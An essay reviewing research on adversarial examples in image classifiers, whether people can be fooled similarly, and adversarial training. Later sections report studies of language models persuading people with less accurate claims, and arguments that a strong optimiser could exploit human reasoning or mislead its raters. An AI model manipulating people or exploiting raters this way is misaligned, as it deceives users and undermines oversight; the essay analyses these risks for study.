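To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way. For each training picture, they chose a target class and altered the picture until the network assigned it to that class. Each change had an L2 length of at most 0.5, or about 0.009 per pixel value if spread evenly. They relabelled each altered picture with its target class, trained a new network on these pictures alone, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

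The researchers chose the targets in two ways. In one version, they picked each target at random, so a picture's label had almost nothing to do with what people see in it. In the other, the target for each class was the next class on the list, so all the pictures labelled "cat" were altered pictures of birds. They ran the same test on a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs, nine ImageNet classes |
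|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels moved to the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 or 11 per cent. The last row is the most informative, because a network that had learned from the visible content of those pictures would call every bird a cat and score close to zero. The new network had never seen a correctly labelled cat, so it could only have learned to recognise cats from the changes made to pictures of birds.

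One objection to the version with random labels is that an attack that pushes a picture towards "cat" may add faint traces of things people do associate with cats. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88 per cent. It is much harder to explain the other version's result this way, because the visible content there points to the wrong answer.

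The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, reports a different objection, from a critic named Wallace. Wallace points out that the first network learned from correct labels, and its knowledge may have leaked into the second through the altered pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that only non-robust features could have leaked, since the alterations contain little else. The reply seems right, but the experiment reveals only patterns that a network had already picked out, and it leaves open how much that network's own workings contributed to them.

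In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures. For each picture, they recorded the activity in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network, then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until it produced the same activity. The resulting picture keeps the features that network used and, ideally, nothing else that predicts the label. They trained a new network on these pictures without adversarial training. As a control, they made another set of pictures the same way, using a conventional network.

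| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, on photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, on photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Conventional, on the robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Conventional, on the control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Changing the data alone thus gave the network some robustness, but not much, and later work found even less. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and measured a robust accuracy of 2.0 per cent at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6 per cent for the adversarially trained network. They suspected that the new network had found other non-robust features in the supposedly clean pictures. When they built another set of pictures from the new network's internal activity, the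 results resembled the control set, in which people see the starting picture instead of the labelled class. Evidently it is hard to make a network learn the patterns people use just by choosing its training pictures.

### Attacks that contain nothing useful

The online journal Distill published a discussion of the first paper, and one reply described adversarial examples that really are defects. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained one target network and ten others of the same design on CIFAR-10. The attack looked for changes that would make the target network give a chosen wrong label while the other ten kept the right one:

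$$L(f, x, y_{\text{targ}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\,[\,L(f_i, x, y)\,]$$

Here $f$ is the target network, the $f_i$ are the other ten, and the attacker minimizes the sum of the losses. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on the target 98.6 per cent of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time. An ordinary attack succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time on the target and 52.1 per cent of the time on a newly trained network.

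Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with labels moved to the next class. A network trained on the special examples labelled 2.5 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly and gave 75.9 per cent the next class's label, as a person taught from those pictures would. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples labelled 23.7 per cent correctly and gave 40.4 per cent the next class's label, so the visible content still had more influence than the hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that the hidden patterns had more influence in their own version, which used a different and smaller limit on changes to the images.

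Nakkiran also built a task with no hidden patterns. The pictures were all black or all white, with slight random noise in the pixels and the wrong label on 10 per cent of them. A simple rule can tell the two kinds apart even when each pixel changes by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted almost all the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then altered its answer on nearly every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. In this task, the learned rule differed from the simple one entirely because the network had fitted the wrong labels.

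Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples use real features. If some do, fixing the defects will not eliminate those.

Larger attacks are more likely to affect other networks. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting points and measured how much each successful attack on the original changed the copies' answers. With a perturbation limit of 3/255, about 40 per cent of the attacks barely affected the copies. At 8/255, only 0.2 per cent did. Attacks designed not to affect other networks were also easier to undo. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes restored the right answer in about 86 per cent of cases, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95 per cent of the time. At the limits researchers usually test, most successful attacks on conventional networks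 therefore seem to use patterns that other networks have also learned.

### Whether the patterns survive other training methods

A pattern that predicts labels may be useless for anything else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that truly useful features, such as those people rely on, should help under many ways of learning. They built robust and non-robust image sets from conventionally labelled data, then trained networks on each set by four methods. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three, which need no labels, were matching two altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal activity and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images.

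On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features worked well with labels but lost most of their usefulness without them. Li and colleagues concluded that these features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

The word "real" makes this conclusion too strong. Training a network to fill in missing patches does little to make it represent a faint pattern that barely affects how a picture looks, even if the pattern correlates with a label. The network's failure to learn the pattern therefore doesn't show that photographs lack it, and the relabelling experiment is good evidence that they contain it. Li and colleagues do show that such a pattern is useful mainly to a learner with one narrow task. That makes it a poor candidate for a natural abstraction, and unlikely to be part of a concept that people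 use for many purposes.

### What networks share

The digits that Szegedy and colleagues altered to fool one network also fooled others, an effect called transfer. Ilyas and colleagues linked transfer to useful features. They took the pictures whose labels had moved to the next class, all altered to fool one network, and trained five network designs on them. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks designed for that network. Nakkiran's special examples fit this trend, since they don't transfer and networks learn nothing useful from them.

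Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. What the networks have in common therefore depends heavily on the task. Agreement between them is weaker evidence about the world than it first appears, because networks trained on the same task can make the same errors. People do not share what the networks have in common, at least for pictures that people label the same way before and after they are altered.

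### Crowded representations

Recent work looks for the source of the problem inside the network. A layer with a few hundred units can represent far more than a few hundred things if each thing has its own direction in the space of activity and few of them occur together. Researchers call this superposition. In this literature "feature" means something represented by such a direction, and since there are more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the layer's activity, $\mathbf{v}_j$ the direction for feature $j$ (with a length of 1) and $a_j$ the strength of that feature, then reading off feature $j$ gives

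$$\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$$

The sum is interference from everything else in the picture. It is small on ordinary inputs because most of the $a_i$ are zero, but an attacker can slightly raise many features at once. If a hundred unrelated features each overlap with "ostrich" by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 adds 1 to the reading for "ostrich". The change looks like noise because it mixes a hundred unrelated features.

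*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small artificial networks became easier to fool as they packed in more features per dimension, but left open how much this explains in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this work with toy networks that squeezed 100 features through 20 units. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For a real image classifier, they had only indirect measurements, which also suggested less superposition in robust networks. However, nobody has a way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on attacks.

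Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed an artificial task in which a formula gives the right answer after any change to the input. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When it had fewer, its features overlapped, and attacks succeeded and closely followed the directions that the overlaps predicted. The arrangement of features also explains when attacks transfer between networks. Only 5 per cent transferred when the parts of the input varied independently and different networks arranged their features differently, but 98 per cent did when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement.

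The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer into networks trained on CIFAR-10 and compared each attack's effect on the remaining classes with the effect that the overlaps predicted. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but do not conclude that it is necessary.

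In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect this account to the earlier one. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak ones. But Elimadi had made the weak features a thirtieth as strong as the others and labeled them non-robust in advance, so the result may not apply to photographs.

If superposition explains much of the effect, a network may represent ostriches quite well and still decode that representation incorrectly when an attacker adds the right mixture of other features. The error would then come from how the network stores and reads the concept rather than from what it learned from the examples, and a network that was larger or had fewer features to store might avoid it.

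### Artefacts

Buckner argues that the patterns image classifiers respond to need not be either real or noise. Some may be artefacts, which are systematic and repeatable effects of the way an instrument interacts with the world. A lens flare, for example, is an effect of the lens and not an object in the scene, but it is still evidence of a bright light. The Doppler effect can make a listener think that a passing train's horn changes its note, but weather forecasters use the same effect to measure speed. An artefact that misleads people at first can thus be good evidence once they understand where it comes from.

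Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green", so the evidence alone cannot explain why we predict green emeralds and not grue ones. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped us to notice some features and not others. Non-robust features are unnatural in this sense, since people do not notice them. But Quine also thought that a mature science would no longer rely on our natural sense of similarity, and Buckner suggests that a science might do well to use patterns that only machines detect. He gives predicting how proteins fold as a speculative example.

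Whether a pattern deserves trust therefore has to be judged case by case, as two recent studies illustrate. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of medical images. Networks trained only on non-robust features beat chance on all five, and reached 59 per cent accuracy on a set of tissue images where guessing scores 11. On the same set, conventional training reached 89 per cent and adversarial training 76, so discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy. But when the researchers blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast, the conventional network fell to 25 per cent on average and the adversarially trained one to 46. The non-robust patterns were good evidence only when the test images matched the training images in source and condition.

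The other study, *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looked for harm on unaltered photographs by comparing conventional and adversarially trained networks on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The conventional network misclassified between 4.3 and 5.0 per cent of the pictures that the adversarially trained network got right. Removing the finest detail from these pictures corrected 31.8 per cent of the conventional network's errors, which the researchers take as a sign that non-robust patterns had misled it. Some of that recovery comes from how they chose the pictures, because the conventional network was wrong about all of them and altering them could not lower its score. Only the conventional network was right on another 8.3 to 12.3 per cent of the pictures, about twice as many, so on balance the patterns helped.

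### When the answer stays the same and the picture does not

Networks can also confidently classify pictures that mean nothing to people. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) evolved such pictures by making random changes to a population of images and keeping those to which a network gave the highest confidence for some class. Leading networks assigned the resulting pictures, some of which looked like television static, to familiar classes with 99.99 per cent confidence. Such pictures need not resemble any photograph. Buckner adds that they can still fool networks after countermeasures, such as rotating the picture or removing noise, that defeat some small perturbations.

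Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, used networks that can run backwards because each pattern of final activity corresponds to exactly one picture. Part of that activity determines the label, and the rest contains the remaining information about the picture. The researchers combined the label part from one picture with the rest from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same output as the first. On handwritten digits and ImageNet, they could change what almost any picture showed this way without changing the network's output.

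Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of a network as a natural image did. They called the results model metamers, after the term for physically different lights that look the same, as when a screen mixes red and green to match yellow. They then asked people what the metamers showed. Metamers from late stages, near the network's output, were often completely unrecognisable, as were those from networks that process sound. Changes to the networks, including adversarial training, made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less reliably than the networks did.

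A network that gives the same answer when a picture of one thing becomes a picture of another, as in these experiments, is missing cues that people use. This counts against a charitable reading of adversarial examples. They could be read as showing that networks have the human concept and merely use extra cues, like people with a fourth type of colour receptor who can distinguish colours that look identical to everyone else. Robust accuracy cannot reveal that cues are missing, because it never penalises a network for keeping its answer when a picture changes.

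Feather and colleagues found that when people couldn't recognise one network's metamers, other networks generally had difficulty recognising them too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, so shared regularities can't explain the mismatch with human perception. The patterns behind ordinary adversarial examples, by contrast, are often common to many networks.

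## Experiments on whether people can be fooled too

A common reply to the argument is that people have adversarial examples too. If a small, well-chosen change to a photograph can make a person mistake a dog for a cat, then being easily fooled by such changes can't be a sign that a concept isn't human.

The usual definition of an adversarial example makes people the judges of the right answer, so by that definition people can't be fooled. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, therefore defined it as an input designed to cause a mistake, by a person or a machine. They assumed that their changes to the pictures were too small to alter what people with unlimited time would see, and tested whether people who saw a picture for a fraction of a second got it wrong.

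Claims that people can be fooled rest on results that vary widely in strength. In some experiments, people guess how a network will label a picture more often than chance. In others, a faint change to a picture shifts people's choices by a few percentage points. Results in which most people report seeing a different object are rare.

### Guessing what a network will say

For *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) collected pictures that other researchers had made to fool networks. Some were evolved patterns or television static. Others were handwritten digits with up to 14 per cent of their pixels altered, photographs with noise confined to about 2 per cent of the pixels, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture. Zhou and Firestone told online participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. The picture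 stayed on the screen until they answered.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who matched the network more often than chance, usually near 90 per cent. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data to calculate how often the average participant matched the network.

| Pictures and choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
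|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Television static, eight pictures to match | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with local noise, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
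| Textured objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. A person who picks at random matches the network on one picture in 48 on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with it, along with half of those who had one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that blindfolded participants would score about 45 per cent by this method. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched the network on half of the pictures. Agreement also depended on a few pictures. One pattern that the network labelled a chain-link fence looks like one. Agreement on 21 of the 48 pictures was no better than chance.

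Dujmović and colleagues then tested what participants were relying on. They showed people ten of the patterns, each with the network's label and three wrong ones. When the wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time. When the wrong labels shared a visible feature with the picture, the figure fell to 28.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. For example, a glowing orange curve could belong to a volcano, a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. The network had picked "volcano" from 1,000 labels with more than 99 per cent confidence. People also did no better than chance at matching the network's labels to new pictures that looked like static.

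A person who guesses the network's answer correctly has not been fooled. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and that a network which must choose a label cannot express the difference. This is a fair defence of a network that calls an orange ring a bagel, but it is weak when a network calls a photograph of a subway train a milk can, because the right label was available.

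Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could guess the network's label for a photograph with faint changes to every pixel. They suggested that the limits of the human eye, rather than human concepts, might explain this. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, even though people see such changes clearly and disregard them.

### A slight pull on people's choices

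Elsayed and colleagues adapted their attack to human vision. They optimised each change against ten networks at once, after adding a stage to the networks' input that blurs a picture as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Thirty-eight people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns. They pressed one of two buttons to classify each picture as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The changes had an L-infinity size of 32 steps out of 255, which is four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget and large enough to notice.

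As a control, the researchers added the same change upside down, which keeps its size and texture but hardly affects networks. People made more mistakes when the change was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same data and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another version, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, people had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane with a change of 40 steps designed to make networks classify it as a dog. They chose "dog" more often than chance, so the change must have carried some information about dogs, not just made the picture harder to recognise.

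The effect was strongest when people were in a hurry. In trials where neither button was right, the bias was reliable only for quick answers. People with no time limit generally gave the original label. However, Veerabadran and colleagues found slightly more errors in an untimed test with cats and dogs (13.5 per cent, against 8.9 per cent for the control), and they concede that some of the original effect may come from changes that cover up important details.

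Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why time helps, but their experiment cannot distinguish between them. The brain has many feedback connections, which the networks they used lack, and these connections may correct a mistaken first impression. Or people may remain easy to fool however long they look, and attacks designed on networks without feedback may fail to carry over.

Veerabadran and colleagues also ran experiments with much smaller changes and no time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. In the most careful version, the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck. The researchers altered one copy to push networks toward classifying it as a cat and the other toward classifying it as a truck, then asked about cats in some blocks of trials and trucks in others. A general preference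 for the sharper or cleaner copy could not produce the predicted answer to both questions.

With changes of only 2 steps out of 255, people made the predicted choice 52 per cent of the time, while a network not used to design the changes made it 85.3 per cent of the time. The human bias averaged between 5 and 7 percentage points over changes of 2 to 16 steps. Changes designed on networks with self-attention, which compare distant parts of a picture directly, affected people more and followed the edges of objects more closely than changes designed on older convolutional networks.

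These results suggest that people pick up on some of the statistical patterns that networks use and that lie behind adversarial examples. But a person who says that one omelette looks slightly more like a cat than another still knows that both are omelettes. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to name single pictures, the participants made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 steps.

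### Changing what people see

An attacker can compute a network's gradient but not a brain's, so attacks on people may fail only because the attacker lacks the information to find better ones. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by recording from electrodes in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. They trained a network to predict the activity at 21 recording sites and used it to design changes to pictures. They then showed the monkey each picture for 100 milliseconds and retrained the network on the responses. Over six days, the attacks became steadily more effective.

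The monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a conventional network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. On average, a change with an L2 length of about 4 raised a site's response to its least preferred kind of picture to the level of its most preferred. At a length of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for preferred pictures. The researchers usually did not think the altered pictures looked like the site's preferred category. In separate tests, people could barely detect changes with a length of 1, though the sites already responded to them.

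Guo and colleagues did not test what the monkey thought the pictures showed. They suggest that either primate vision is less robust than everyone assumes, or some later process combines many neurons and corrects their errors. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues studied groups of face-selective neurons. A classifier using the neurons' activity could tell human faces from monkey faces about 98 per cent of the time, yet it classified some altered human faces as monkeys. Combining neurons evidently doesn't remove every error, but these image changes were plainly visible and much larger than those Guo and colleagues used, with L2 lengths of 21 to 43.

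Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) report the strongest results on people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They altered pictures to fool adversarially trained networks, using changes with an L2 length of up to 30. They showed the pictures for 200 milliseconds each to 119 online participants, who then chose among nine kinds of animal: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

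Changes designed using a conventional network had almost no effect on people. With changes of length 30 designed using an adversarially trained network, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers designed changes to make people see a particular animal, people chose that animal 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent expected from guessing. The disruption was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing does not explain it, though it may explain the earlier effects.

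Blending in a photograph of the target animal up to the same L2 length did not work, and random changes of that length do not disturb people either. The direction of the change matters for people, as it does for networks. The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the target animal 55 per cent of the time. Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes from one perceived object to another "wormholes". People needed changes about twice as large as networks did to be disrupted by the same amount.

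### Could a small change turn a cat into a rocket?

Stanislav Fort, who drew the analogy between vision and human values, doubts that people have this weakness. He thinks human vision works in a fundamentally different way, and that no small change to a picture of a cat could make a person take it for a rocket. Other researchers suspect that such changes exist and that an attacker with full access to the brain could find them.

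Whether the animal experiment counts against Fort depends on what "small" means. The lengths below are for a 224-by-224-pixel picture. For changes given in steps, the length assumes that every value changes by the full amount.

| Change | L2 length |
|---|---|
| Smallest change in the monkey experiment | 1 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.7 |
| 2 steps out of 255, the smallest change Veerabadran and colleagues used | 3 |
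| 8 steps, the usual CIFAR-10 budget | 12 |
| 16 steps, their largest change | 24 |
| Main limit in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues | 30 |
| 32 steps, as in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues | 49 |
| Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs | 130 |

A change of length 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between photographs, but it is enough to shift every value by about 20 steps, or to replace a patch of about 52 by 52 pixels, a twentieth of the picture, with part of another photograph. Guo and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the animal experiment, had earlier warned that above a length of about 20 an attacker can trivially fool people by pasting in an object, citing *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). Gaziv and colleagues compared their changes with blending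 but not with pasting, so their results do not show how much better the wormholes work than pasting.

The choice of categories also matters. All nine were animals, which share eyes, limbs and textures. Participants could not answer "something odd" or "a dog that someone has altered", or report seeing a non-animal such as a rocket. Gaziv and colleagues say they do not know whether every picture has a wormhole nearby, or whether wormholes lead to every category.

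Their experiment does refute the assumption that if people's answers are stable under random changes of this length, they are stable under every such change. It does not refute Fort's claim for changes that people cannot see, and it does not test the claim for categories as far apart as cats and rockets.

It is also unclear whether the participants made a mistake. With the spider and the snake, people answer better when they look longer. With the altered animals, they still report the new animal after 800 milliseconds, and the network gives the same answer. The researchers may simply have found a small change that turns a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. In that case the picture is not an adversarial example for either the person or the network, and the experiment shows that their decision boundaries lie close together in at least some directions. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles*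 instead describes attacks on these networks as attacks on us too. Either way, people and these networks are both sensitive to changes that look meaningful, while conventional networks are not limited to such changes.

### Whether illusions count

Ordinary visual illusions seem to show more simply that people can be fooled, since an illusion is a picture designed to make viewers get a question wrong. Elsayed and colleagues set illusions aside because they are generally not small changes to natural photographs, and nobody makes them by optimising against a network. Both reasons concern how illusions are made, not whether they fool people.

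Illusions differ from the failures of image classifiers because the viewer can go on to correct the mistaken belief. Someone who measures two equal lines learns that they are equal, even if one still looks longer. An illusion is therefore an adversarial example for human vision, but usually not for the human concept.

To use this defence, a person needs a reason for suspicion and an independent way to check. They can settle a question about length with a ruler, and may be able to settle one about a spider with a second look. No instrument can establish that an altered picture is "really" of a dog, though a record of how someone made it might. Elsayed and colleagues admit that it is philosophically difficult to say what an image shows once it is no longer a picture of a real object. Some judgements of value are similarly hard to check. A person can check an honest-sounding statement against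 the facts, but can check whether an outcome is good only by thinking longer or asking other people, who may be fooled in the same way.

### Steering choices and opinions

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, applied adversarial attacks to human choices instead of images. They trained a network to predict people's next moves in a simple game, trained an adversary to steer that network, and then tested the adversary on new participants. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and the adversary set which squares would give a reward before each choice. Although it had to assign the same number of rewards to each square, it led people to choose its target about 70 per cent of the time. It assigned rewards to the target when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when they were unlikely to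 choose that square.

In another task, people had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another. The adversary changed only the order of the symbols, and errors rose by nearly a quarter.

Each reward or symbol in these tasks was ordinary, and only the sequence was unusual. The players in the first game learned sensibly from the payments they received, but the adversary had selected what they would see. That game is closer to the worry about values than a distorted photograph is, because the error is in what people come to prefer.

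Experiments on persuasion use language instead of rewards. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or a language model. When the model had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64.4 per cent of the cases where human and model were not equally persuasive. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

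*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), is the largest of these studies, with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both methods also tended to make the model's claims less accurate.

Changing one's mind in a debate is not necessarily a mistake, and a shift of 4 or 10 points is far smaller than the near-total failure of an attacked image classifier. The loss of accuracy is more worrying because it suggests that searching for whatever changes people's minds leads away from what should change them, much as searching for high scores under a learned concept leads away from the human concept. Newer models have also surpassed the ones used in these experiments, so the effects may now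 be larger.

### Whether human values have the same weakness

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, has argued that people's values may fail in the way that learned concepts do. Dai sees a person as partly a collection of modules trained by evolution and experience, with no designer to foresee unusual inputs. Machine-learning systems built that way go wrong on unfamiliar and manipulated inputs, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. Dai had thought of people as having occasional bugs in rare cases, but the analogy led Dai to suspect that they behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations.

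If that is right, an AI system that faithfully serves its users could still be dangerous, because it could bring them new technologies, arguments and circumstances faster than they can judge them. Obedience would not help if the people giving the orders had already gone wrong.

One researcher replied that people can reason explicitly and can often tell when a problem is beyond them. Quick moral reactions may well be badly wrong in new environments, but explicit reasoning has worked in conditions very different from those people evolved in. Adversarial examples for networks, by contrast, are failures very close to the training data. Dai answered that reasoning also has adversarial examples, which are extremely persuasive but wrong arguments. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, and people feel confused when the two conflict, but both can err in the same direction when someone wants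 to believe something. Dai suggested that human persuaders have already exploited this in cults and conspiracy theories, and expected a much more powerful optimiser to exploit it more effectively.

Paul Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, but asked what else the comparison with machine learning contributes, since the details of the problem and the available remedies seem quite different from those for attacks on networks. His objection is reasonable, because Dai's conclusion could be true even if no small change to a picture had ever fooled anyone, and the perceptual experiments add little support for it. History is better evidence that people can be led into terrible judgements, although it does not show how small the safe region is.

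In a forum discussion of the monkey experiment, one participant reasoned that the cortex has much the same structure throughout, so a person's concept of "good" is probably about as robust as their concept of "dog". Since trained networks already match the monkey's neurons, the participant argued, a machine could have a concept of "good" as robust as a person's. The same participant also argued the opposite. If an optimiser could arrange a person's surroundings to make the brain's "virtue detectors" fire as strongly as possible, the result would feel virtuous to that person and to nobody else, which would mean alignment is so hard that it does not even work on humans. The experiment recorded only 21 sites in one animal's visual cortex, which is far too little evidence for either conclusion.

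### Different failures and a less secure standard

Even if people do have adversarial examples, this defeats only the crude argument that anything easy to fool must have alien concepts. The six-step version depends on people and networks sorting inputs differently. Answering it would require showing that they fail on the same inputs, and mostly they don't. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike, and offered people four plausible labels for each. Two networks chosen at random agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10 per cent. People agreed with one another more often than they did with the networks.

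Networks can also miss changes that people notice. Tramèr and colleagues found small changes to pictures that altered human labellers' answers but not those of networks built to resist such changes. In some cases, a mathematical proof guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same. These are failures of the networks by the human standard, and the fact that people can be fooled too does not excuse them.

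Human fallibility makes human judgement a less secure standard for assessing networks. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) describes pictures generated to lie on a network's boundary between two categories. People disagreed about many of them, and the researchers used further pictures of this kind to try to steer individual viewers towards different answers. Such pictures have no single human answer to compare with a network's.

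The difficulty is greater when people supply the labels for a system that searches hard for inputs that score well. Even if a model's concepts matched those of its human raters exactly, the search would find whatever misleads the raters. The reader of Davis's essay who objected that adversarial training on values has no source of correct labels also considered asking people directly, but thought this would be slow and expensive, and frightening if people's own grasp of their values already has adversarial examples.

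## Networks trained to resist attack, compared with people

Adversarial training is the most successful known way to make networks harder to fool, so it is the best available test of whether the difference between machine and human concepts is a lasting feature of learned concepts or a side effect of how developers usually train networks.

### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training pictures low. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the highest loss that an attacker could cause by altering it:

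$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes within the perturbation budget. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization.

To approximate the inner maximum, the training program starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

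Each step is Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack with a step size of $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any value that has exceeded the budget to the nearest allowed value. If the budget is 8/255 and a value has moved 10/255 from the original, the projection resets it to 8/255 from the original. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 each. After the last step, the program adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels, and moves on to the next batch.

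No search of this kind can prove that it has found the worst change. As a check, the researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were nearly identical, with no outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. There could still be a worse change that a gradient search would miss.

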